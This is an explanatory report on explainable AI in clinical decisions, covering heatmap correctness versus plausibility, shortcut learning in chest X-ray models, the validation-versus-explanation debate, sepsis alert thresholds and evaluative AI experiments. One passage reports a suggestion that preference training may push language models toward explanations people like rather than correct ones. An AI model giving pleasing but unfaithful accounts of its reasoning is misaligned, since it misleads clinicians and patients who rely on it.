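# AI explanations in clinical decisions: testing whether they improve human understanding as well as whether they are accurate

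## What an AI explanation is and what can be tested about it

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people reasons for, or information about, the outputs of an AI system. In medicine those outputs are mostly diagnoses and risk scores. For example, software marks a suspicious region on a mammogram, or estimates from blood values how likely a patient is to deteriorate, and a clinician decides what to do about it. Many such systems are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why one patient received a high score and another a low one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites a definition of an AI explanation as an attempt to convey the internal state or logic that leads an algorithm to a decision. Such an attempt can misreport what drove the system, or report it accurately but fail to improve the reader's understanding. Philosophers,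 computer scientists and radiologists have separately arrived at parts of the view that clinical AI needs a test for each of these failures, often using different words for the same thing.

In an invented case, a man comes to an emergency department short of breath. A technician X-rays his chest with a portable scanner, and a model returns "pneumonia, 91%" with a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that supposedly contributed most to the output. The man has heart failure and no pneumonia. Portable X-rays carry a small scanner label in one corner, and most of those in the model's training data came from a ward full of pneumonia patients, so the label raised his score. The physician on duty sees the score and the heatmap, but she does not know that he has heart failure or that the label affected the score.

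Predictive accuracy is how often the model's output is right about the patient. A model that is right nine times in ten can still be wrong about this man. Correctness is how closely the explanation reflects what drove the output. The scanner label drove the output here, so a heatmap that highlights the label is correct and one that highlights the lower left lung is incorrect, regardless of what the man has. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The lung heatmap is much more plausible because a physician expects to find pneumonia in a lung. Epistemic value is what the explanation adds to the physician's understanding, justified beliefs and ability to detect errors.

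Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility with its correctness, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may then be the worst outcome. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, adds that nobody can tell such an explanation from a correct one by looking at it.

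Terms for how well an explanation matches the model are inconsistent. Jacovi and Goldberg list faithfulness, fidelity, descriptive accuracy and several other names for roughly the same property. NIST (2021), the US government's standards institute, calls it "explanation accuracy" and separates it from its "meaningful" principle, which requires that users can understand the explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) also uses "accuracy" for an explanation's fidelity to the model. "Algorithmic accuracy" can therefore refer to how often a model is right about patients or to how well an explanation matches the model, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the other. From here on, this report uses "predictive accuracy" only for the first meaning and "correctness" only for the second.

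### How the properties come apart

Real networks have behaved much like the invented one. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, where 34.2% and 1.2% of images showed pneumonia. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen image without it. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Their network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Because those heatmaps came from the hospital-identifying network, they show that a pneumonia network could have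 used the token, but not that it did.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that heatmaps for their COVID-19 networks frequently highlighted the markers that distinguish a patient's left from right. These markers differed in style between the infected and uninfected image collections. The team then swapped markers between images. Inserting a marker in the style common among infected patients raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmaps had correctly identified a feature the networks used, and so revealed that the predictions depended partly on something medically irrelevant.

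An odd-looking heatmap isn't automatically trustworthy either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component of an image network that concentrated on corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled the same component in a diagnostic version of the network, the predicted label changed at nearly the same rate in those images (4.9%) as in the rest (5.2%). They infer that other components carry the same information. The results fit about as well with the explanation that the outputs never depended much on the text.

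Correctness and epistemic value can thus vary separately, and the emergency physician could find herself in any of four positions.

| | Physician better informed | Physician worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct explanation** | The colour lies on the scanner label, which did drive the output. She discounts the 91% and looks for another cause. | The colour lies on the scanner label, which did drive the output. She decides that the model only ever reads labels, and ignores it next week when it is right. |
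| **Incorrect explanation** | The colour has no connection with what drove the output, but it happens to look ragged whenever the model is wrong. She becomes suspicious and checks. | The colour lies on the lung, although the label drove the output. She takes it as confirmation and treats the man for pneumonia. |

Overreliance is following wrong AI advice, as the physician does when the colour lies on the lung. Radiologists also speak of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite conflicting clinical evidence. Underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice, and a correct explanation can cause it. A heatmap applies to one output for one patient, but *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes how users form beliefs about the model's general behaviour that such local explanations cannot support.

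The case of the incorrect but helpful explanation began as a thought experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights than without them, but would learn nothing true about how the classifier works. Good decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is correct. Epistemic value also has more than one component, since the physician with the ragged heatmap catches the error while holding a false belief about its cause.

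Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps could help identify false findings on X-rays from three sites in the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of their models' positive findings were false. For each finding, they scored how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, then measured how well this score separated true findings from false ones, where 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means perfectly. For one network at the hospital that supplied the training data, the result was 0.484 for the heatmap score and 0.646 for a simple measure of the model's confidence. In Hanoi, the results were 0.618 and 0.685. No radiologist judged the heatmaps, so concentration on the chest is only a rough stand-in for plausibility. Still, the study gives physicians little reason to trust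 an output because its heatmap highlights a sensible area.

### The formats explanations take

A heatmap is one way to display a feature attribution, a post hoc explanation that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. A separate method produces a post hoc explanation after the model is trained, and the explanation only approximates what drove the output. Grad-CAM and LIME are two such methods that recur in the clinical literature. Grad-CAM works on networks whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where some learned pattern occurs. It computes how much the score for "pneumonia" would change with a small change in each grid, and uses the results as weights to add up the grids. It then stretches the positive part of the sum over the X-ray. LIME cuts the image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records the model's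 output each time. It then fits a simple model to these records and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a model's average risk estimate is 10%. Its estimate is 20% given only the patient's temperature, 40% given only a blood marker of inflammation, and 70% given both. Temperature raises the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after the blood marker, so SHAP credits it with the average, 20. The blood marker adds 30 or 50 points, so its credit is 40. The two credits add up to 60 points, the full rise from 10% to 70%.

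These methods define contribution differently and can disagree about the same image. In one of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested, LIME's chest-concentration scores correlated only weakly with those from Grad-CAM and SHAP. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) generalizes this, arguing that one output nearly always has many possible explanations and that the only complete one, the full model with its training data, would be incomprehensible. One has to know what an explanation claims before calling it incorrect.

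Explanations that show similar cases are closer to how doctors already reason. The software searches an archive for earlier patients whose images produced similar values inside the network, and shows them with their diagnoses. The physician can then compare them with her own patient. She should ask which patients the archive contains and what "similar" means, because images with similar values inside the network may not look similar to a radiologist. If the scanner label dominates those values, the closest matches will be other portable X-rays, many of them from the pneumonia ward.

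Prototype models learn typical image parts for each diagnosis during training and score a new image by its resemblance to them. The comparison they display is part of that calculation, so no separate method has to reconstruct it. These models therefore seem interpretable by design, though Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any such description as a claim that still needs a test. A prototype can also be misleading, because a network could learn a label in the corner of the image as typical of pneumonia.

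A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output. For laboratory data, it may be one sentence, such as "a lower inflammation marker would have brought the score under the threshold." For images, a generative model has to redraw the picture. When DeGrave and colleagues did this with their X-rays, the redrawn images showed altered lungs and also added or missing side markers, which exposed the shortcut again. *RoentMod* (2025) lists counterfactual editing among the main ways to find shortcuts in medical image models, and notes that one earlier editor hallucinated, adding content nobody had asked for. A counterfactual describes the model, not the patient, so lowering the marker would not necessarily make anyone healthier.

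Text written by a language model is the newest format and the most natural to read. A system can print a paragraph about consolidation in the left lower lobe beside its diagnosis, but that paragraph may have little to do with the computation behind the diagnosis. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences may push language models towards explanations that people like, at the expense of correct ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring the correctness of such text as an open problem. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studies fake review detection, describes a general "epistemic double bind" in which explanations that track the model tend to be unusable, while those people can use tend to be only loosely related to what the model did.

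### Three levels of evaluation

The distinction between testing an explanation and testing its reader comes largely from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they sorted evaluations by how closely each one resembles the real situation.

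Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and the real task, or a shortened version of it. Doctors make diagnoses with the explanation, and researchers check whether the doctors find more errors. An important baseline, in the researchers' view, is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than physicians. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or do forward simulation. In forward simulation, they see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation, or functional evaluation for short, has no participants and scores the explanation by a formal criterion.

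The meaning of that last level has changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant measuring proxies for interpretability, such as sparsity (how few inputs a model uses), and thought these most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. Four years later, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) described functional evaluation as a check on how well the explanation reflects the model. This is the usual meaning today, and it mostly omits the condition about prior human experiments. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) again consider correctness and understanding together. They describe correctness as a property of the explanation and understanding as a state of the user, and say that a benefit to the user depends on a link between the two that researchers have seldom tested.

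Correctness and understanding are easy to confuse in forward simulation, where participants predict a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg mention it as a way to measure whether an explanation matches the model, while Baer and colleagues use it to measure understanding. A participant may predict badly because the explanation was incorrect or because they misread a correct one, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Baer and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simulated classifier, so they know in advance how correct each explanation is.

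User-centred assessment tests explanations by their effects on their intended users. A forward simulation with lay volunteers does not meet that standard for a tool intended for radiologists, though it may be a sensible first step. Studies with clinicians and real tasks usually measure the quality of decisions, and the result depends a good deal on the comparison chosen. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference in a person's accuracy with it and without it. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person and AI together to do better than either alone. Suppose the emergency physician is right about 80 patients in 100 on her own, 83 when she sees the model's output, and 85 when she also sees the heatmap. The heatmap has added two correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If the model alone is right about 88, there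 is no complementarity, because the model is more accurate alone than the two are together.

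## Philosophical arguments about whether clinicians need explanations

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether clinicians need explanations. If they don't, it would matter much less whether an explanation is correct or helps its reader. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions on black boxes, systems so complex that nobody can follow how they get from input to output. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if she receives a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified once the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices.

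Under the Explanation View, an explanation is necessary, and under the Validation View, validation is sufficient, so the two views conflict over any validated system that lacks an explanation. Both could also be false, because validation might not be enough and a post hoc explanation might still be the wrong thing to add.

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, make a good test case. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) lists them among the AI tools now in use across Britain's National Health Service. Suppose a woman is recovering from bowel surgery when the ward's software raises an alert. The hospital has validated the software on its own patients, and sepsis followed 30 of every 100 alerts. The doctor on duty finds that she has no fever and normal blood pressure, and is chatting with her neighbour. Antibiotics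 have side effects, but waiting may let an infection spread.

### Validation without explanation

The best-known argument for the Validation View is Alex John London's, which *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) summarises and then disputes. Physicians often cannot say how a treatment works, and this harms neither their practice nor their patients. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Evidence that these drugs work justifies using them, and London thinks evidence of accuracy should likewise justify using AI. Theory has also misled physicians. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) quotes London's warning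 that patients suffer when the demand for explanations is put ahead of careful testing.

One reply is that accuracy alone is not enough. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce resources, so a patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else could ask for more than an accuracy figure. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (2024) responds to the claim that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that preferring the more accurate black box may be the lethal prejudice instead, because a system's benefits depend on how clinicians interpret its outputs.

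The comparison with drugs has weaknesses too. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become unreliable. In their example, a model learns to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep overdiagnosing people who live nearby, and some of them will have unnecessary surgery. The sepsis alert would become unreliable in a similar way if the surgeons switched to a technique that raised heart rates without causing infections. Yoon (2021) adds that the methods for appraising drugs do not fully cover models that make high-risk decisions in place of clinicians.

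Even a thorough and recent validation might not give the doctor on the surgical ward the figure she needs. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients with an alert looked ill on examination, and 26 of those developed sepsis. The other 50 looked well, and 4 of them developed it. Her patient looks well, so the relevant risk is 4 in 50, or 8%, not the 30% the hospital reports. A defender of the Validation View can accept this, because a more detailed validation would provide the right figure.

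Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more careful version of the view. They rely on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even when the believer cannot explain that process. People trust their eyesight in this way without knowing any optics. Computational reliabilism extends the idea to computer systems, and its formal definition compares two probabilities:

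P(next results are trustworthy | a reliable system produced them) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results were right by luck)

The inequality sets no minimum for how reliable a system must be. To judge whether a system is reliable enough, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators that Durán had developed with Formanek for computer simulations. One, verification and validation, compares the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data. Another, robustness analysis, checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or a distortion in it. The other two are the history of successful and failed implementations, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma stress that reliability is local, noting that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

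Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on post hoc explanations. A heatmap comes from a second algorithm, which the doctor understands no better than the first. If she trusts the alert because of the heatmap, she needs a reason to trust the heatmap, and a third algorithm would only postpone the problem. By their own standard, however, she does not need to see inside the second algorithm. If tests showed that the heatmap method usually identifies what drove a model's output, she would be justified in trusting its heatmaps, just as a good record justifies trust in the alerts. Their argument therefore supports testing explanations for correctness more than it supports doing without them. Durán and Jongsma also allow that transparency could be a further indicator of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, and Véliz and colleagues ask how that fits with the rest of their position.

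Reliabilism does not settle the disagreement on the ward either, because a competent doctor's bedside examination is also fairly reliable. The doctor therefore has some justification for believing that the patient is well and some for believing that the patient isn't. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes this as the reconciliation problem, in which clinicians who cannot understand how a system reached its output have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. This claim is too strong as stated, since the 8% figure would help the doctor a good deal, but few hospitals could supply such a figure for every combination of findings.

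### Holm's case for explanation

Holm accepts that validation gives a clinician good reason to think a system is right. His defence of the Explanation View starts from the other requirements of evidence-based medicine, which combines the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. Clinicians use their expertise partly to judge whether the evidence applies to a particular patient. They take the patient's values into account through shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together from the same information.

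In an example Holm borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm concludes that decisions doctors and patients make together require explanations. For other decisions, he allows that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough.

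A post hoc explanation might not answer this woman's question, because it describes what drove the ranking, and she wants to know why the operation would be better for her. That is a question about cancer and surgery. Durán and Jongsma say that physicians must be able to explain what the treatments imply, not how the algorithm works. They want the system to list several suitable treatments, with risks and side effects, because they think it is the lack of choice that threatens her autonomy. Véliz and colleagues give Holm's conclusion better support. A recommendation may contain judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither patient nor doctor can easily find those judgements if the system is opaque.

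Sepsis is less suited to shared deliberation. The woman on the ward either has it or doesn't, and she and her doctor have little to weigh up until they have some idea which. Holm's point about expertise still applies, because the doctor has to judge how much weight to give the alert for a patient who looks this well. Suppose the software lists the inputs that contributed most to the patient's score, and the first is a blood culture that a colleague ordered that morning. In past records, doctors mostly ordered cultures when they suspected an infection, so the order raised the score, but this colleague ordered it routinely. If the list is correct, the alert partly reflects a suspicion that nobody had, and the doctor can discount it. If the list instead begins with a worrying blood result that the doctor hasn't seen yet, she has reason to doubt her own examination. She cannot tell which situation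 she is in from an overall accuracy figure.

In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) would require both a post hoc explanation and validation that includes a prospective trial in a real clinic. She accepts less explanation when little is at stake, as with an algorithm that scores knee osteoarthritis at a Danish hospital to help sort patients referred for MRI scans. A sepsis alert is hard to fit into this scheme because the stakes call for a fuller explanation, but the urgency leaves clinicians less time to read it.

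In *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, McCradden and Stedman (2024) consider the question from the position of a clinician who has to defend a decision afterwards. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024), McCradden says that clinicians typically take a heatmap for an explanation, but new evidence suggests it may nudge them towards less accurate decisions when the tool is wrong. An explanation is thus not sufficient for a good decision, and it may not be necessary either. In an article of the same title about the same work in ANMJ, an Australian nursing journal, Stedman says that reasonable judgements have historically rested on all the evidence and resources available to the clinician. He also worries that giving more weight to the AI's output draws attention away from the patient's wishes, culture and circumstances.

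This is good advice for the ward. The doctor can inspect the wound, repeat the blood tests and return in an hour, and she could defend that decision without knowing why the alert went off. But the alert is part of the evidence, and whether she ignores it or acts on it, she has to decide how much weight to give it. To do that sensibly, she needs validation results or an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes a definition of a sufficient explanation as whatever gives a physician enough justification to act or not to act. By that definition, a good validation study might count as an explanation.

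### What it takes to understand a model

Under Holm's Explanation View, an explanation must enable the clinician to understand, not just give her information. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, observe that the field still lacks a clear definition of "understanding". Philosophers commonly distinguish it from true belief. Suppose the doctor reads, correctly, that the blood culture order contributed to the alert. She now has a true belief about the alert, but to understand it she would have to grasp how the output depends on the order. For example, she would need to know whether the alert would have fired without the order, or whether the order matters only when the patient also has a fast pulse. Being able to answer such "what if" questions shows an understanding that she would not get from merely memorising the list of contributing factors.

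Speith and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite on the importance of prediction, define understanding by what a person can do. They list six groups of abilities, and the later ones tend to be more demanding. Suppose the score behind the alert is 12%. The doctor can recognise this output if she knows the number is the chance of sepsis and not its severity. She can assess it if she can tell when such an output is inadequate. She can predict if she can anticipate the score for another patient, and intervene if she knows what to change to get a different score. The last two groups are explaining the system and designing one. A developer may need all six, but the doctor mostly needs to assess outputs.

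This account has the advantage that researchers can test abilities, whereas they cannot observe someone grasping a dependency. Asking people how well they understand is a poor substitute, since experiments have found that people overrate their understanding. But abilities can rest on false beliefs, as they did for the emergency physician with the ragged heatmap.

Predicting a model's outputs and assessing them are also quite different skills. Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors who can predict how a change in the input would alter the output have some causal understanding of the system, and so can better judge how much weight to give it. This works only if they can also tell which dependencies make medical sense. A doctor can do so for the routine blood culture, but when the model relies on a subtle interaction between two blood values, she might predict every score correctly and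 still not know whether the model is right about her patient.

### Whether a partly false explanation can help

Rudin, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, objects that any post hoc explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be equal to it and nobody would need the original. Holm answers with Fleisher's comparison to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. That assumption is false, yet the law correctly describes how the pressure of ordinary air rises with temperature and helps people understand why. Páez, also quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, makes the same point about idealised models and thought experiments in general.

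Physicists can rely on the gas law because they know where it becomes inaccurate, such as near the point where a gas condenses. Holm concedes that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of validated scientific models.

In the sepsis example, suppose a culture order adds 8 percentage points to the score if the patient's pulse is above 100, and 1 point otherwise. The woman's pulse is 105, and the software displays "culture order: +8" without the condition. The doctor can correctly infer that her patient's score would have been 4% without the order, too low for an alert. She might also wrongly infer that the order would add 8 points for a patient whose pulse is below 100. Leaving out the condition doesn't harm tonight's decision, but it would mislead her if she treated the 8 points as a general rule about alerts after routine cultures.

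A partly false explanation can thus give understanding if its errors do not affect the questions the reader needs to answer. The heatmap that coloured a lung when a scanner label had driven the output does not meet this condition, because it would lead the physician to expect the output to change if the lung looked different and to stay the same if the label were removed.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, whose explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements. One of their examples suggests why the mismatch can matter. A manager says he is rejecting a project for lack of money when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the project, but raising the funds would not change his mind.

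Sullivan, whose work Theunissen and Browning draw on, argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, and much less by the model's opacity. Theunissen and Browning illustrate this with a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors detect melanoma mainly by its appearance, and the system learned from images of skin, so they can see why it might work without following its calculations. If they also know that most of the images showed light skin, they know when to be sceptical, and they need no post hoc explanation for either judgement.

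The link is harder to establish for sepsis, which has no single visible sign, so developers have to decide which past patients count as having had it. They might count everyone with certain blood values who received antibiotics. If doctors had given many of those patients antibiotics as a precaution, the software would partly have learned to predict prescribing. The doctor could know every dependency in the model, including the one between pulse and culture orders, and still not know that the software was partly predicting prescribing.

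### Choices that explanations of single outputs leave out

Theunissen and Browning argue that accuracy scores and post hoc explanations are useful to clinicians only when they also have what the two call an institutional explanation. This covers who designed a system and for what purpose, how clinicians took part, which data the system was trained on, where it works and how often someone audits it. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs, but it performed poorly on the dim and off-centre ones that nurses took in real clinics. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from the records company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning find this defensible at first, when the alternatives were no better, but not eight months later,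 when hospitals were using the same algorithm even though the virus and the patients had changed.

Theunissen and Browning discuss a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors found this absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. London replied that the network was right about outcomes, because hospitals treat asthma patients more aggressively, so more of them survive. Theunissen and Browning point out that a typical post hoc explanation would have correctly named asthma as the main reason for the low score, but this would not have helped the doctors understand it. The doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed the usual care for each kind of patient. A low sepsis score for someone already on antibiotics would be ambiguous in the same way.

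Theunissen and Browning call the danger of relying on such a system when it is unreliable an epistemic risk. They treat other choices, such as the threshold at which software raises an alert, as non-epistemic because these depend on values as well as evidence. Suppose a patient has sepsis with probability p, and missing a case is k times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Leaving the patient untreated then has an expected harm of p × k, and treating her has an expected harm of 1 − p. Treatment is better when p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + k). The designers should therefore set the threshold at 5% if they consider a missed case 19 times as bad, and at 20% if they consider it 4 times as bad.

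The woman's score of 12% triggers an alert at the first setting but not at the second. The model and the list of inputs that contributed to her score are the same at both settings. Someone has judged how bad a missed infection is compared with a needless course of antibiotics, and no explanation of her score would reveal that judgment.

The alert seems to contradict the doctor's examination if she takes it to mean that the patient has sepsis. If she knows that it fires at a 5% risk, most of the contradiction disappears, because a patient can look well and still have an 8% chance of sepsis. She then has to decide whether 8% is enough to justify antibiotics, which it is under the first set of values but not the second. Durán and Jongsma describe a similar split among doctors who care for preterm babies. When an algorithm predicts a late-onset infection, some give antibiotics at once and others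 wait for symptoms, and both groups say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that a justified belief in an output does not yet justify acting on it.

Patients bear the consequences when nobody can give such an account. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend who had finished chemotherapy when a system predicted that another round would make her cancer less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to accept, but they could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for or when it had last been evaluated. She had to weigh its prediction against how miserable the treatment had made her. An institutional explanation would have answered several of her questions. But it would be the same for every patient, so the doctor on the surgical ward could not have learned from it that a routine blood culture had raised a particular patient's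 score.

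## Models of how a clinician and an AI system share a decision

Researchers have proposed several procedures for sharing a decision between a clinician and an AI system. Each procedure sets who sees what and in which order. The clinician makes the final decision in all of them, but the explanation has a different purpose in each. The doctor on the surgical ward, for example, saw the sepsis alert before she examined her patient. If she had done the examination first and found the patient well, she might have given the alert less weight. She might also have preferred a list of the findings for and against sepsis to an alert.

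### Recommend and explain

In the usual design, the model produces one diagnosis or score, a separate method adds an explanation, and the clinician accepts or rejects the result. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues call this "recommend and defend" in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), and Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza call it "oracular" in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*. The explanation is meant to help the clinician judge whether the system's reasoning is sound for the patient, so that she follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

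Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that this gives the clinician a second problem to solve. Besides working out which disease would explain the patient's symptoms, the clinician now has to work out what would explain the software's output. Miller describes both as abductive reasoning, in which a person forms hypotheses that could explain an observation and then judges how likely each one is. But the hypotheses are diseases in the first case and computations in the second.

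Many experiments have tested whether explanations improve decisions in this design. Miller concludes that the explanations usually have little effect, though he cites exceptions. He also concludes that most participants don't engage with them closely, and notes that the participants were mostly laypeople with little at stake.

### Evaluative AI

Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, in which the system offers evidence for and against hypotheses and doesn't necessarily recommend any of them. He illustrates it with a skin lesion that could fall into any of seven categories. Suppose a man shows a dermatologist a spot on his back that sometimes bleeds. Under the recommend-and-explain approach, the software returns "basal cell carcinoma", a common skin cancer that rarely spreads, and cites the spot's location, colour, scarring and bleeding. The dermatologist can see these for herself, so she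 agrees. The software may not mention that the spot is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour, which in Miller's example all count against this diagnosis.

Under evaluative AI, the software removes the unlikely diagnoses and highlights the remaining three: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. The dermatologist chooses which to examine. If she opens basal cell carcinoma, she sees the four findings for it and the three against it. Asymmetry and a recent change of colour are common warning signs of melanoma, so she opens melanoma next and compares the evidence. She might then decide on a biopsy without learning which diagnosis the software would have ranked first.

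The design follows research suggesting that experts tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence about each one. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore. Clinicians responding to a sepsis alert would often lack that time.

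Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, made the proposal computable with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of the other candidates. The ratio is 4, so the weight of bleeding is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. If 20% of basal cell carcinomas are asymmetric, compared with 60% of the others, the ratio is 1/3 and the weight is −1.10. If the two findings occur independently within each group, the weights add up to 0.29, the logarithm of 4/3. If the odds of basal cell carcinoma were 1 to 2 beforehand, they are now 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. Bleeding alone would have given a probability of 67%, so an explanation that mentioned only the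 bleeding would have made the diagnosis seem much more likely than it is.

However, these probabilities come from a model that can be wrong. Le and colleagues suggest that a clinician who notices a high weight on dense hair in the image should set that weight to zero. This works for hair, which she can see is irrelevant, but not for errors she cannot notice. For the experiment in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) sorted SHAP scores into evidence for a hypothesis (positive contributions) and evidence against it (negative contributions). This evidence still describes the model, so if a network relied on scanner labels to detect pneumonia, a correct attribution would list the label as evidence for pneumonia. Evaluative AI therefore needs tests of correctness as much as the design it is meant to replace does.

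### Tests of evaluative AI

Evaluative AI is meant to give clinicians evidence about the patient so they can test their own hypotheses. Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 laypeople, who judged from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. When the model was wrong, 74% of the first group's answers matched its answer, compared with 53% of the second group's. When the model was right, 18% of the first group's answers differed from its answer, compared with 24% of the second group's. The second group also scored better on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence, and it took no longer.

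The model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If the same rates held for a medical model that was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, showing evidence for every option would prevent at most 21 errors among those 100 cases and add about 60 among the other 900. The rates might well change with a better model, but the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI would help with an accurate one. The evidence itself could also mislead people. For one house, it pointed to a medium price and every participant followed it, but the true price was high.

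Kornowicz found a less favourable result. He asked 375 laypeople in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Participants in his evaluative AI group saw the evidence only if they clicked on it, which is closer to Miller's idea of a user in control. Only 63% opened both sides of the evidence for all four people. The group's estimates were no better than those of people without AI, and took 52 seconds each, compared with 41 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. With four estimates per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. However, the evaluative AI group mentioned about half as many personal characteristics as the unaided group when explaining their reasoning in writing, which gives little sign that they were testing their own hypotheses.

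Average accuracy might hide a change in the kind of error people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 laypeople judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. They measured separately how well participants could tell a real theme from a false one and how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Accuracy was similar in all groups. Participants who received recommendations needed less evidence than unaided participants, and the shift was largest in the group that also received explanations. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

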